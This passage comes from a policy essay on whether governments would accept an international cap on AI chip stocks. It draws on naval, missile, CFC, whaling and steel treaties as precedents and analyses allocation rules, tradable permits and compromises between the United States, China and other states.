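Even the definition of a ton was controversial. Naval Gazing explains that the obvious method was to weigh each ship with some of its fuel and supplies on board, but the United States objected because its ships needed a lot of fuel to cross the Pacific, and counting it would have used up more of the American allowance. The final definition left out fuel and the boilers' reserve water. A chip treaty would involve similar arguments, because a country whose chips have fast memory would want the limit to count arithmetic speed instead of memory speed.

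Any member could end the treaty as early as the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the treaty's limit for a single ship.

### Missile launchers without a limit on warheads

By the late 1960s the United States had stopped adding missile launchers, while the Soviet Union was still building them quickly. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), banned new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles from July of that year. The United States had 1,054 of these launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The agreement also capped submarine missile launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but either side could reach its cap only by dismantling older launchers.

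The two governments counted launchers because satellites could see them. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement didn't limit warheads. Article IV allowed both sides to modernise their missiles.

The United States was already fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. By about 1978 its launchers held roughly the following missiles:

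| American missile | Launchers | Targets per missile | Total targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Minuteman II and Titan II | 504 | 1 | 504 |
| Poseidon (submarines) | 496 | about 10 | 4,960 |
| Polaris (submarines) | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| **Total** | **1,710** | | **about 7,300** |

The number of launchers was the same as in 1972, but they could hit more than four times as many targets as with one warhead each. The upgrade had begun in 1970, before the freeze, and took about eight years. A fixed stock of chips could make an equal gain much faster. If its inference output multiplied by 1.5 to 3 each year, the range estimated earlier, it would quadruple in roughly one to three and a half years. That growth would help a cap meant to spare commerce, but it would weaken one meant to slow AI research, as the added warheads weakened SALT I.

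The Soviet Union improved its missiles too. The agreement banned converting silos for light missiles to hold heavy ones, but American negotiators failed to secure an agreed definition of "heavy". The United States could only announce its own definition, which didn't bind the Soviet Union. A few years later the Soviet Union put the SS-19, a much larger missile with up to six warheads, into silos built for a lighter one.

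SALT I let the United States and the Soviet Union finish silos under active construction. Both agreed to obey its limits from the day they signed it, May 26, 1972, although it did not take effect until October 3. A chip treaty would need a similar promise to prevent a rush of installations before it took effect.

The 1972 SALT I freeze on missile launchers cost very little money. The Americans had no plans to build more launchers in the next few years, the Soviets could spend on better missiles instead, and no civilian industry needed missile silos. The main American complaint was that the Soviet Union had higher ceilings, and Congress asked that any later treaty set equal ones. Both governments accepted the inequality because the agreement lasted only five years. Either side could also leave on six months' notice. The Department of State (1972) told President Nixon that the agreement was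 limited in scope and time, and the Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as a holding action to give negotiators more time.

When the agreement expired in 1977, both countries said they would continue to observe it while they negotiated. The next treaty, SALT II, restricted missiles with multiple warheads, but the US Senate never ratified it. The two countries did not have a ratified limit on total warheads until START I, which they signed in 1991 and which took effect in 1994. Negotiators had taken more than two decades to move from counting launchers to counting the warheads they could carry.

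### Chemicals that companies could replace

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators and cars, filled spray cans and insulating foam, and cleaned electronic circuit boards. They also damaged the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Like AI chips, and unlike warships and missiles, CFCs were civilian products with many uses, so the Montreal Protocol, which limited their production, is the most useful of the four treaties for estimating what a chip cap might cost.

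The Montreal Protocol used 1986 as its baseline. It limited each country's "calculated level", the total tonnes of its chemicals after weighting each by its power to destroy ozone compared with CFC-11. A country that used ten tonnes of CFC-113, which has a rating of 0.8, counted as using eight. H100-equivalents weight chips in the same way. The protocol defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country without factories also had a limit.

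UNEP's *Article 2A* gives the terms of the freeze. Consumption could not exceed the 1986 level from the seventh month after the protocol took effect, which was July 1989. Production could be up to 10 percent higher, in part to supply poorer countries. Governments then tightened the later steps twice as substitutes improved:

| Limit on CFC consumption, as a share of 1986 | Original schedule (1987) | Revised in 1990 | Revised in 1992 |
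|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | from mid-1989 | from mid-1989 | from mid-1989 |
| 80 percent | from mid-1993 | replaced | replaced |
| 50 percent | from mid-1998 | from 1995 | replaced |
| 25 percent | none | none | from 1994 |
| 15 percent | none | from 1997 | replaced |
| Zero | none | from 2000 | from 1996 |

The 1990 revision, reprinted by the US Marine Mammal Commission, allowed 150 percent of the 1986 level between July 1991 and December 1992. Because that period was 18 months long, the yearly limit stayed at 100 percent.

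Under the original schedule in the *Montreal Protocol*, the cut to 50 percent would happen automatically unless governments voted to stop it. Stopping it required two-thirds of the countries voting, and those countries had to represent at least two-thirds of consumption. A few large users therefore could not block the cut by refusing to agree. Countries with small CFC industries could also transfer production allowances between them, which let them close inefficient plants without lowering their combined output.

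The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018) let a country add the output of unfinished factories to its 1986 baseline if they met three deadlines. The country had to have provided for them in national legislation before January 1987, construction had to be under way or contracted before the protocol was signed that September, and the factories had to be finished by the end of 1990. The legislation test is a useful model for chips because a company that rushes to sign a contract still cannot change what a parliament approved the year before.

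Before the Montreal Protocol, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long term and prevent about $3.6 trillion of damage, mostly deaths from skin cancer. Benefits that large relative to the cost gave the United States reason to act even if other countries didn't. Costs turned out lower than expected. In 1988 the agency expected that halving CFC use would cost about $3.55 per kilogram avoided. Five years later, it estimated that a complete and faster phase-out would cost about $2.45 per kilogram, almost a third less.

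A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the world $235 billion between 1987 and 2060. That averages about $3.2 billion a year, or $6 billion to $7 billion a year in today's money. By comparison, the low estimate for freezing the American stock of AI chips alone is $11 billion in the first year and about $370 billion in the second.

The cost was low mostly because CFCs had substitutes. The largest producer, the American company DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs but got only about 2 percent of its revenue from them. It could sell replacement chemicals at higher prices, and it preferred a worldwide rule to an American one that didn't bind its foreign competitors. Some users found they didn't need a replacement. The Canadian company Northern Telecom spent about $1 million on new ways to make circuit boards without CFC cleaning and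 saved about $4 million within a few years.

Consumers and companies in rich countries paid most of the cost of phasing out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, through new equipment and more expensive coolants. Poorer countries with low CFC consumption got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 rich countries set up a fund to cover the poorer countries' extra costs of switching, with up to $240 million for its first three years. It has since provided more than $4 billion. India and China joined the protocol after the fund was set up. Trade rules also encouraged countries to join, since members would not buy CFCs from countries that stayed out.

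A country can leave the Montreal Protocol on one year's notice after its first four years, but none has, and all UN members belong. The ozone layer is recovering, but many of the replacement chemicals were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are strong greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to reduce HFCs as well.

Some factories also cheated. In 2018 and 2019, scientists who measured the air found that eastern China was releasing thousands of tonnes of banned CFC-11 a year. Emissions dropped soon after they published their results. Inspectors could not find hidden AI chips this way, because an undeclared data centre gives off heat but no distinctive chemical that could be detected in neighbouring countries.

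### A ban on whaling that whalers could refuse

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The ban was meant to be temporary, with a review by 1990. Most of the countries that voted for it had no whaling industry, so it cost them nothing. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against.

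Those countries did not have to obey, because a member could exempt itself from any decision by objecting within 90 days, according to Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission*. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did so, according to the *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983 and Japan withdrew its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988, but Norway and Russia never have.

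The commission's own list, *Total catches since 1986*, covers the years up to the 2018–19 season and gives the legal basis for each catch. Adding up its entries produces these totals:

| Legal basis | Main countries | Whales |
|---|---|---|
| Objection to the ban | Norway, Soviet Union, Japan | about 25,600 |
| Permit for scientific research | Japan | about 18,500 |
| Reservation made on rejoining | Iceland | about 1,300 |
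| Subsistence hunting, illegal and unconfirmed catches | Russia, Denmark (Greenland), United States | about 11,400 |
| **Total** | | **56,809** |

About 80 percent of the whales killed under the "zero" limit were caught under objections, reservations or research permits. Japan gave up its objection after the United States threatened its access to fish in American waters. American fleets soon took over those waters, so Japan lost the access it had hoped to keep. After giving up its objection, Japan began issuing research permits for the Antarctic. Its catch there fell from 1,941 whales in 1986–87 to 273 a year later, but rose above 800 in 2005–06. Much of the meat was sold.

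The ban still reduced whaling a great deal. Statista's *Whaling No End in Sight* gives 6,718 reported kills in 1986 and 1,213 in 2023. Norway killed about 2,000 minke whales a year before the ban, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Its largest catch since the ban, according to the commission's list, was 736 in 2014. Falling demand probably explains much of the decline. Petroleum and vegetable oils had replaced whale oil decades earlier, and by the mid-1980s Japan ate less than a tenth as much whale meat as in the early 1960s.

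Whalers and a few coastal towns bore the cost of the commercial whaling ban, and the International Whaling Commission gave them no compensation. Iceland left the commission in 1992, later rejoined with a reservation that exempted it from the ban, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The ban has survived, and supporters of whaling withdrew their latest proposal in October (Kessler, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026). Iceland's government plans a bill in February that could end whaling there. That would leave only Norway and Japan with commercial hunts (AsiaOne, *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated*, 2026). Iceland's last active whaling company told Reuters that it expected to survive (Gronholt-Pedersen, *Iceland's Last Whaling Company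 Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban*, 2026).

Countries without AI industries could form a majority and pass a similar cap on chips. The cap would do little if the United States and China, which together have more than 80 percent of the computing power, could exempt themselves by objecting.

### When governments accepted the cost

The next table compares the four agreements with a cap on AI chips. Most of the sizes are rough.

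| | Size relative to the economy | Growth of demand | Substitutes | Compensation | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warships | US Navy about 1 percent of GDP, Japan's about 3 percent | Depended on rivals | Cruisers and carriers | None between countries | Two years' notice, from the end of 1934 |
| Missile launchers | US strategic forces under 1 percent of GDP | Rising in the Soviet Union, flat in the United States | More warheads per missile | None | Six months' notice, and a five-year term |
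| CFCs | A little over 0.01 percent of world output | A few percent a year | Good for most uses within ten years | A fund for poorer countries | One year's notice after four years |
| Whaling | Far below 0.01 percent of world output | Falling | Other oils and meats | None | Objection within 90 days, or about six months' notice |
| AI chips | Investment about 3 percent of US GDP | About fourfold a year in the middle scenario | Small models on personal devices, for 2 to 30 percent of use | Not yet negotiated | Not yet negotiated |

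Among the items in the four treaties, only Japan's naval spending was as large, relative to the economy, as American AI investment is now. Japan accepted a limit because it saved money. A chip cap would also prevent spending, but most companies expect to earn that money back from customers, whereas navies did not expect to profit from battleships.

Easy exits seem to have made governments more willing to sign, but they don't explain how long the agreements lasted. The Montreal Protocol is among the easiest to leave and has lost no members. Japan left the naval treaty because it wanted a bigger fleet than it was allowed, and it left the whaling commission because it wanted to hunt whales. A country would gain very little by leaving the Montreal Protocol, since better chemicals are now cheap and other members would restrict its trade. With demand for AI growing fourfold a year, the reward for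 leaving a chip treaty would increase every year unless efficiency grew as fast.

None of the four agreements limited a general-purpose input for which civilian demand was multiplying each year. CFCs came closest, since many industries used them, but demand for them grew by only a few percent a year. None of these treaties is therefore evidence that governments would accept the growing cost of a chip freeze.

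### German steel and other near misses

The closest counterexample is probably the limit on German steel, which was as general-purpose an input as any, after the Second World War. In 1946 the Allies capped German production at 5.8 million tonnes a year to prevent the country from rearming. Output in the western zones was then only about 2.5 million tonnes, well below the cap. But as the economy recovered, production nearly doubled in 1948 and rose by about another two-thirds in 1949.

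The Allies raised the limit on German steel production before it could do much damage. The Americans and British set it at 10.7 million tonnes a year for their zones in 1947, and a 1949 agreement set it at 11.1 million for all of West Germany. In 1950 West Germany exceeded the cap, making about 12 million tonnes. The Western countries permitted the excess because the Korean War had begun and they wanted the steel for their own defence, and within two years the limit was gone. It had lasted only about six years, even though the Allies occupied the country and Germany had no right to refuse. Governments that could leave a chip treaty whenever they liked would probably be at least as quick to raise a cap that constrained them.

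Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement resembles a cap on AI chips in form, because it limited the equipment a country could run. Iran agreed to run no more than 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its main enrichment plant for ten years, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. The aim was to lengthen the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb, which rose from two or three months to about a year. In return, other countries lifted sanctions. The civilian cost was small because Iran's only nuclear power station ran on Russian fuel. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

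The world's nuclear generating capacity rose about eightfold in the 1970s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, limited how countries could use nuclear material but not how many reactors they could build. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to make them and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. India never joined, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

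## Terms on which states might accept a cap

A government's terms for accepting a cap depend mainly on how many chips the country holds, whether the country makes them, and how much AI its people buy from abroad.

### Four kinds of country

The United States would give up the most growth but might gain money at first. In the low estimate of a freeze, owners of American chips collect $90 billion of scarcity rent in the first year, while their customers lose $101 billion. If foreigners bear more than about 11 percent of the customers' losses, Americans gain overall. If demand quadruples again in the second year, that threshold rises to about 38 percent. North America accounts for less than half of spending on OpenRouter, so the foreign share could plausibly exceed both thresholds. But the calculation leaves out $290 billion to $370 billion of stranded investment.

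The American debate is mostly about staying ahead of China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies keep their lead, and names access to chips as the most important ingredient. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have little time to pull ahead. An American negotiator would therefore probably insist on a cap proportional to each country's current stock, inspections inside China, and continued export controls.

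A freeze would appeal to China because it would stop the American lead from growing. The United States has about 38 million H100e and China about 5 million, a gap of 33 million. If both stocks grew 2.6-fold in a year, the gap would reach 86 million. But a freeze would also strand the chip industry China is building. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, describes a plan for a national network of data centres in which 80 percent of the chips would be Chinese-made, although Chinese factories may not make enough of them by 2028.

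Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If Chan (2026) is right, a cap that restricted everyday use would hurt China's main goal much more than a limit on the largest training runs would. China would probably accept a cap on chip stocks only if it left China room to catch up, and would probably also ask for an end to export controls.

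Taiwan and South Korea would lose a lot and gain almost nothing. The 33 million H100e that companies are buying in 2026 are worth roughly $430 billion at $13,000 each. If owners replaced only worn-out chips, sales could fall to 7 percent of that for a few years, and designers and manufacturers would lose about $400 billion of revenue a year. Their lost profits would be smaller, but a tax on $90 billion of scarcity rent might still not cover them. Both governments would want owners to be free to replace chips early, which would preserve about a third of sales. They could bargain hard, because a cap would be difficult to enforce without inspectors in their factories. Many Taiwanese believe the world's need for their chips helps deter a Chinese attack, so Taiwan might ask for security guarantees too.

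The American government currently wants these countries' help to expand the industry. The National's *the US announced new initiatives to expand the Pax Silica AI project* (2026) describes an American-led group that aims to secure supply chains for chips, minerals and energy and to "unleash the economic potential of the new AI age".

Under a cap, countries that buy their AI from abroad would pay more for it and find it harder to reduce their dependence. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies can't compete alone but could build frontier models together. It puts the EU's share of the world's AI computing power at 5 percent, which would be about 2.7 million H100e at the end of 2026. That is more than OpenAI used a year earlier, but European companies already use those chips for other work and could not buy more under a freeze. Countries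 that rely on foreign AI would demand either permission to expand their small chip stocks or a firm promise of access to foreign services.

### Who would have to stop building

Negotiators would have to agree on a world total and then divide it. Suppose the world holds 100 units of computing power, each equal to half a million H100e, and the agreement allows 200. The *Blueprint* puts the United States' share of the present stock at 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the EU's at 5 percent, which leaves 5 percent for everyone else. Epoch AI puts China's share at only 10 percent, but the difference hardly affects the results. The table uses rounded shares of world population (4, 17, 6 and 73 percent, in the same order) and of world GDP (26, 17, 17 and 40 percent).

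| Rule for dividing 200 units | United States (has 75) | China (has 15) | EU (has 5) | Everyone else (has 5) | Who must stop building now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceilings for the four | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | United States, which must also give up 25 |
| Shares of present stock | 150 | 30 | 10 | 10 | Nobody |
| Population | 8 | 34 | 12 | 146 | United States, which must also give up 67 |
| GDP | 52 | 34 | 34 | 80 | United States, which must also give up 23 |
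| GDP, with tradable permits | 75, after buying 23 | 34 | 34 | 57, after selling 23 | Nobody who can buy enough permits |

Only the rule based on present stock lets the United States keep building without paying. At recent growth rates, every country would reach its ceiling under that rule in about nine months, and China would then be held to one-fifth of the American total while the agreement lasted. China does best under equal ceilings, and does as well under a rule based on population as under one based on GDP. India would prefer the population rule, which would give it about 35 units, slightly more than China would get.

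If the agreement froze the world's stock at 100 units instead of 200, the numbers in the first four rows would halve. Every country would have to stop adding chips immediately under the present-stock rule, and the United States would have to give up roughly two-thirds or more of its chips under the other three.

The size of an equal ceiling also depends on which countries are parties. If about 190 countries each had the same ceiling, as most countries did under the American quotas of 2025, each would get about one unit, and the United States would have to give up nearly all of its chips.

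Tradable permits would let chips go where customers value them most without raising the world total. In the low estimate of a freeze, scarcity adds $2,700 a year to the rent of an H100e. At that price, the United States would pay about $31 billion a year for the 23 units it lacks under the GDP rule. If negotiators allocated permits by population, it would pay about $90 billion, mostly to poorer countries, which Congress would find hard to approve. A government that planned to abandon the agreement could also buy permits first, so the treaty would need to limit how many each country could hold. According to Astral Codex Ten, *Plan A* uses tradable permits more narrowly, keeping them in reserve for consumer hardware in case production approaches twice its current level.

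The choice of rule also affects how honestly governments would report their chips. If allowances were based on shares of present stock, each government would have a reason to exaggerate its holdings, while under the other rules a country near its ceiling would have a reason to hide chips. Smuggling also complicates the baseline. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If that figure covers all the computing equipment, it equals about a million H100s, perhaps a fifth of China's stock. The Chinese government would have to declare these chips to have them counted in its baseline, and the American government would have to accept that smuggled chips had earned China a larger allowance.

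### What people asked for in 2026

Support for slowing AI grew quickly in 2026, but none of the main public statements asks for a limit on every country's chips. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* stresses that the employees want the tools ready and are not asking for a slowdown now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that one reason they went to the government is that any lab that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals.

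Amodei's November essay also concerns the pace of development. Besides the speed limit on AI that improves AI, he wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, and a way to pace the frontier. He considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He does want to limit the number of chips in one country, China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that in September he asked the United States to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Mowshowitz (2026) lists three bills on chip controls that Amodei now supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Equal caps on chips for China and the United States would undo the lead he wants to protect.

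Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*, meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He was objecting to any regulation of development on these companies' terms, not to limits on chip numbers. But his complaint would apply even more strongly to a stock cap, because the companies that already own the most chips would earn scarcity rent. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects from the other side that Amodei relies too little on international agreement. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by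 talks on a long joint slowdown.

In September, President Trump dismissed calls to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). At the end of the month, he announced a voluntary safety accord with AI companies and backed more data centres (TechSpot, 2026, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*).

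The Chinese government talks more readily about risk and cooperation, but not about limiting its own chips. Asked about Amodei's September essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called on all parties to work together. Castillo and Chan also report that China's minister of state security wants to speed up the creation of a system for managing AI security risks. At the Washington summit later that month, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). These statements are about governing AI in general.

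The summit produced an AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) mentions no limit on training, pace or chips.

### Why they might refuse, and what could change their minds

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes a strong case that the American and Chinese governments would refuse a deal. Both may fear losing control of AI, but they would still disagree about who keeps the lead. *Plan A* offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions the American government would least like to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to the Chinese government. A stock cap avoids part of this problem because it would not require anyone to share algorithms.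 Dividing the chips raises the problem again, because every rule in the table either preserves the American lead or makes the United States give up chips or pay for permits.

The economic cost makes states even more likely to refuse a cap, because a government that feared a large training run could get more safety for less money by limiting training. It would need another reason to cap chips, such as fear of what millions of AI agents could do together.

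A serious incident could give states a reason to accept a cap. American public opinion already favours a slowdown. In an October poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try pacing soon as incidents mount, and warns that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

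A freeze would be tempting in such a crisis because a few governments could stop deliveries from a few factories within days. But it wouldn't stop the chips already in use, which would probably be the ones involved in the incident. Incidents also don't always lead to limits. Two months after the break-in at Hugging Face in July, the American president was promoting more data centres.

A shortage would also make a cap easier to accept, because the cap would have almost no economic cost. If a lack of electricity allowed the American stock to grow only 1.6-fold in a year, from 38 million to 61 million H100e, instead of reaching 99 million, a cap at 61 million would cost nothing that year. If Chinese factories could supply only another 3 million, China could accept a ceiling of 8 million on the same basis. Each government could tell its public that it had given up nothing. However, the agreement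 would not restrain either stock until new power plants or factories ended the shortage, and the governments would then have to decide whether they really wanted a cap. The agreement's main value would be that inspectors and a register were already in place by then.

### Compromises and how much restraint they give up

Governments could cap the growth of each country's stock instead of its size. If every country could add 50 percent a year, the American stock would reach 128 million H100e after three years and China's 17 million. Both would still be restrained, since each stock would be less than a fifth of what 2.6-fold yearly growth would produce. But the gap between them would more than triple, to 111 million. If China could instead double its stock each year while the United States added 50 percent, China would catch up after about seven years. The American government might accept losing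 its lead in seven years more easily than losing it immediately, especially if it could leave the agreement before then. The drawback of either rule is that the world's stock would keep growing indefinitely.

An exemption for verified inference would protect customers but would require a definition of who counts as one. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for American law, offers a possible model. AI companies would have to devote at least, say, 70 percent of their computing to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Auditors inside the companies would check the split.

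A percentage limit alone would not hold research down for long. If companies under this rule owned all 99 million H100e that the United States might have in a year, the unexempted 5 percent would be about 5 million, compared with the roughly 3 million that the five leading labs together used for research at the end of 2025. An international version would therefore need an absolute ceiling on unexempted chips. Inspectors would also have to check who the customers were, because a lab could sell inference to a friendly company that did AI research on its behalf.

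Guaranteed access to foreign cloud services could persuade importing countries to accept low caps. The host country would promise to serve them at the same prices as its own citizens, even in a shortage. If the host served them within its existing cap, the cap would remain as strict, but domestic customers would share the shortage. If it received an extra allowance for them, the cap would loosen as foreign demand grew. With half of American inference going abroad, the allowance would start at about 9.5 million H100e.

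Importers would have good reason to doubt the guarantee. The United States has just shown that it can restrict access to rented chips, in its November rule on Chinese customers. A treaty could let a country build its own data centres if its supplier broke the guarantee, but construction might take two years. The parties would also have to agree on whose models the guarantee covers. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services already help Chinese models spread abroad. The American government might not want to guarantee access for those models.

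The last compromise would hold a stock cap in reserve. Countries would first agree to limit training and other uses, and to keep a register of their chips. If one expelled inspectors or carried out a prohibited run, the others would stop its chip deliveries. Customers would pay nothing extra while everyone complied. Scher and colleagues also favour building their agreement in stages.

This gives up most of a cap's advance restraint, since stocks would keep growing until someone broke the rules, and the violator would keep its existing chips. The threat of a supply cutoff would work best against countries that import all their chips. China could continue to make its own, and Taiwan would be very reluctant to stop supplying the United States, which it depends on for its defence. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* relies on a harsher threat, in which the parties deliberately make it possible for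 each to destroy the others' computing hardware.
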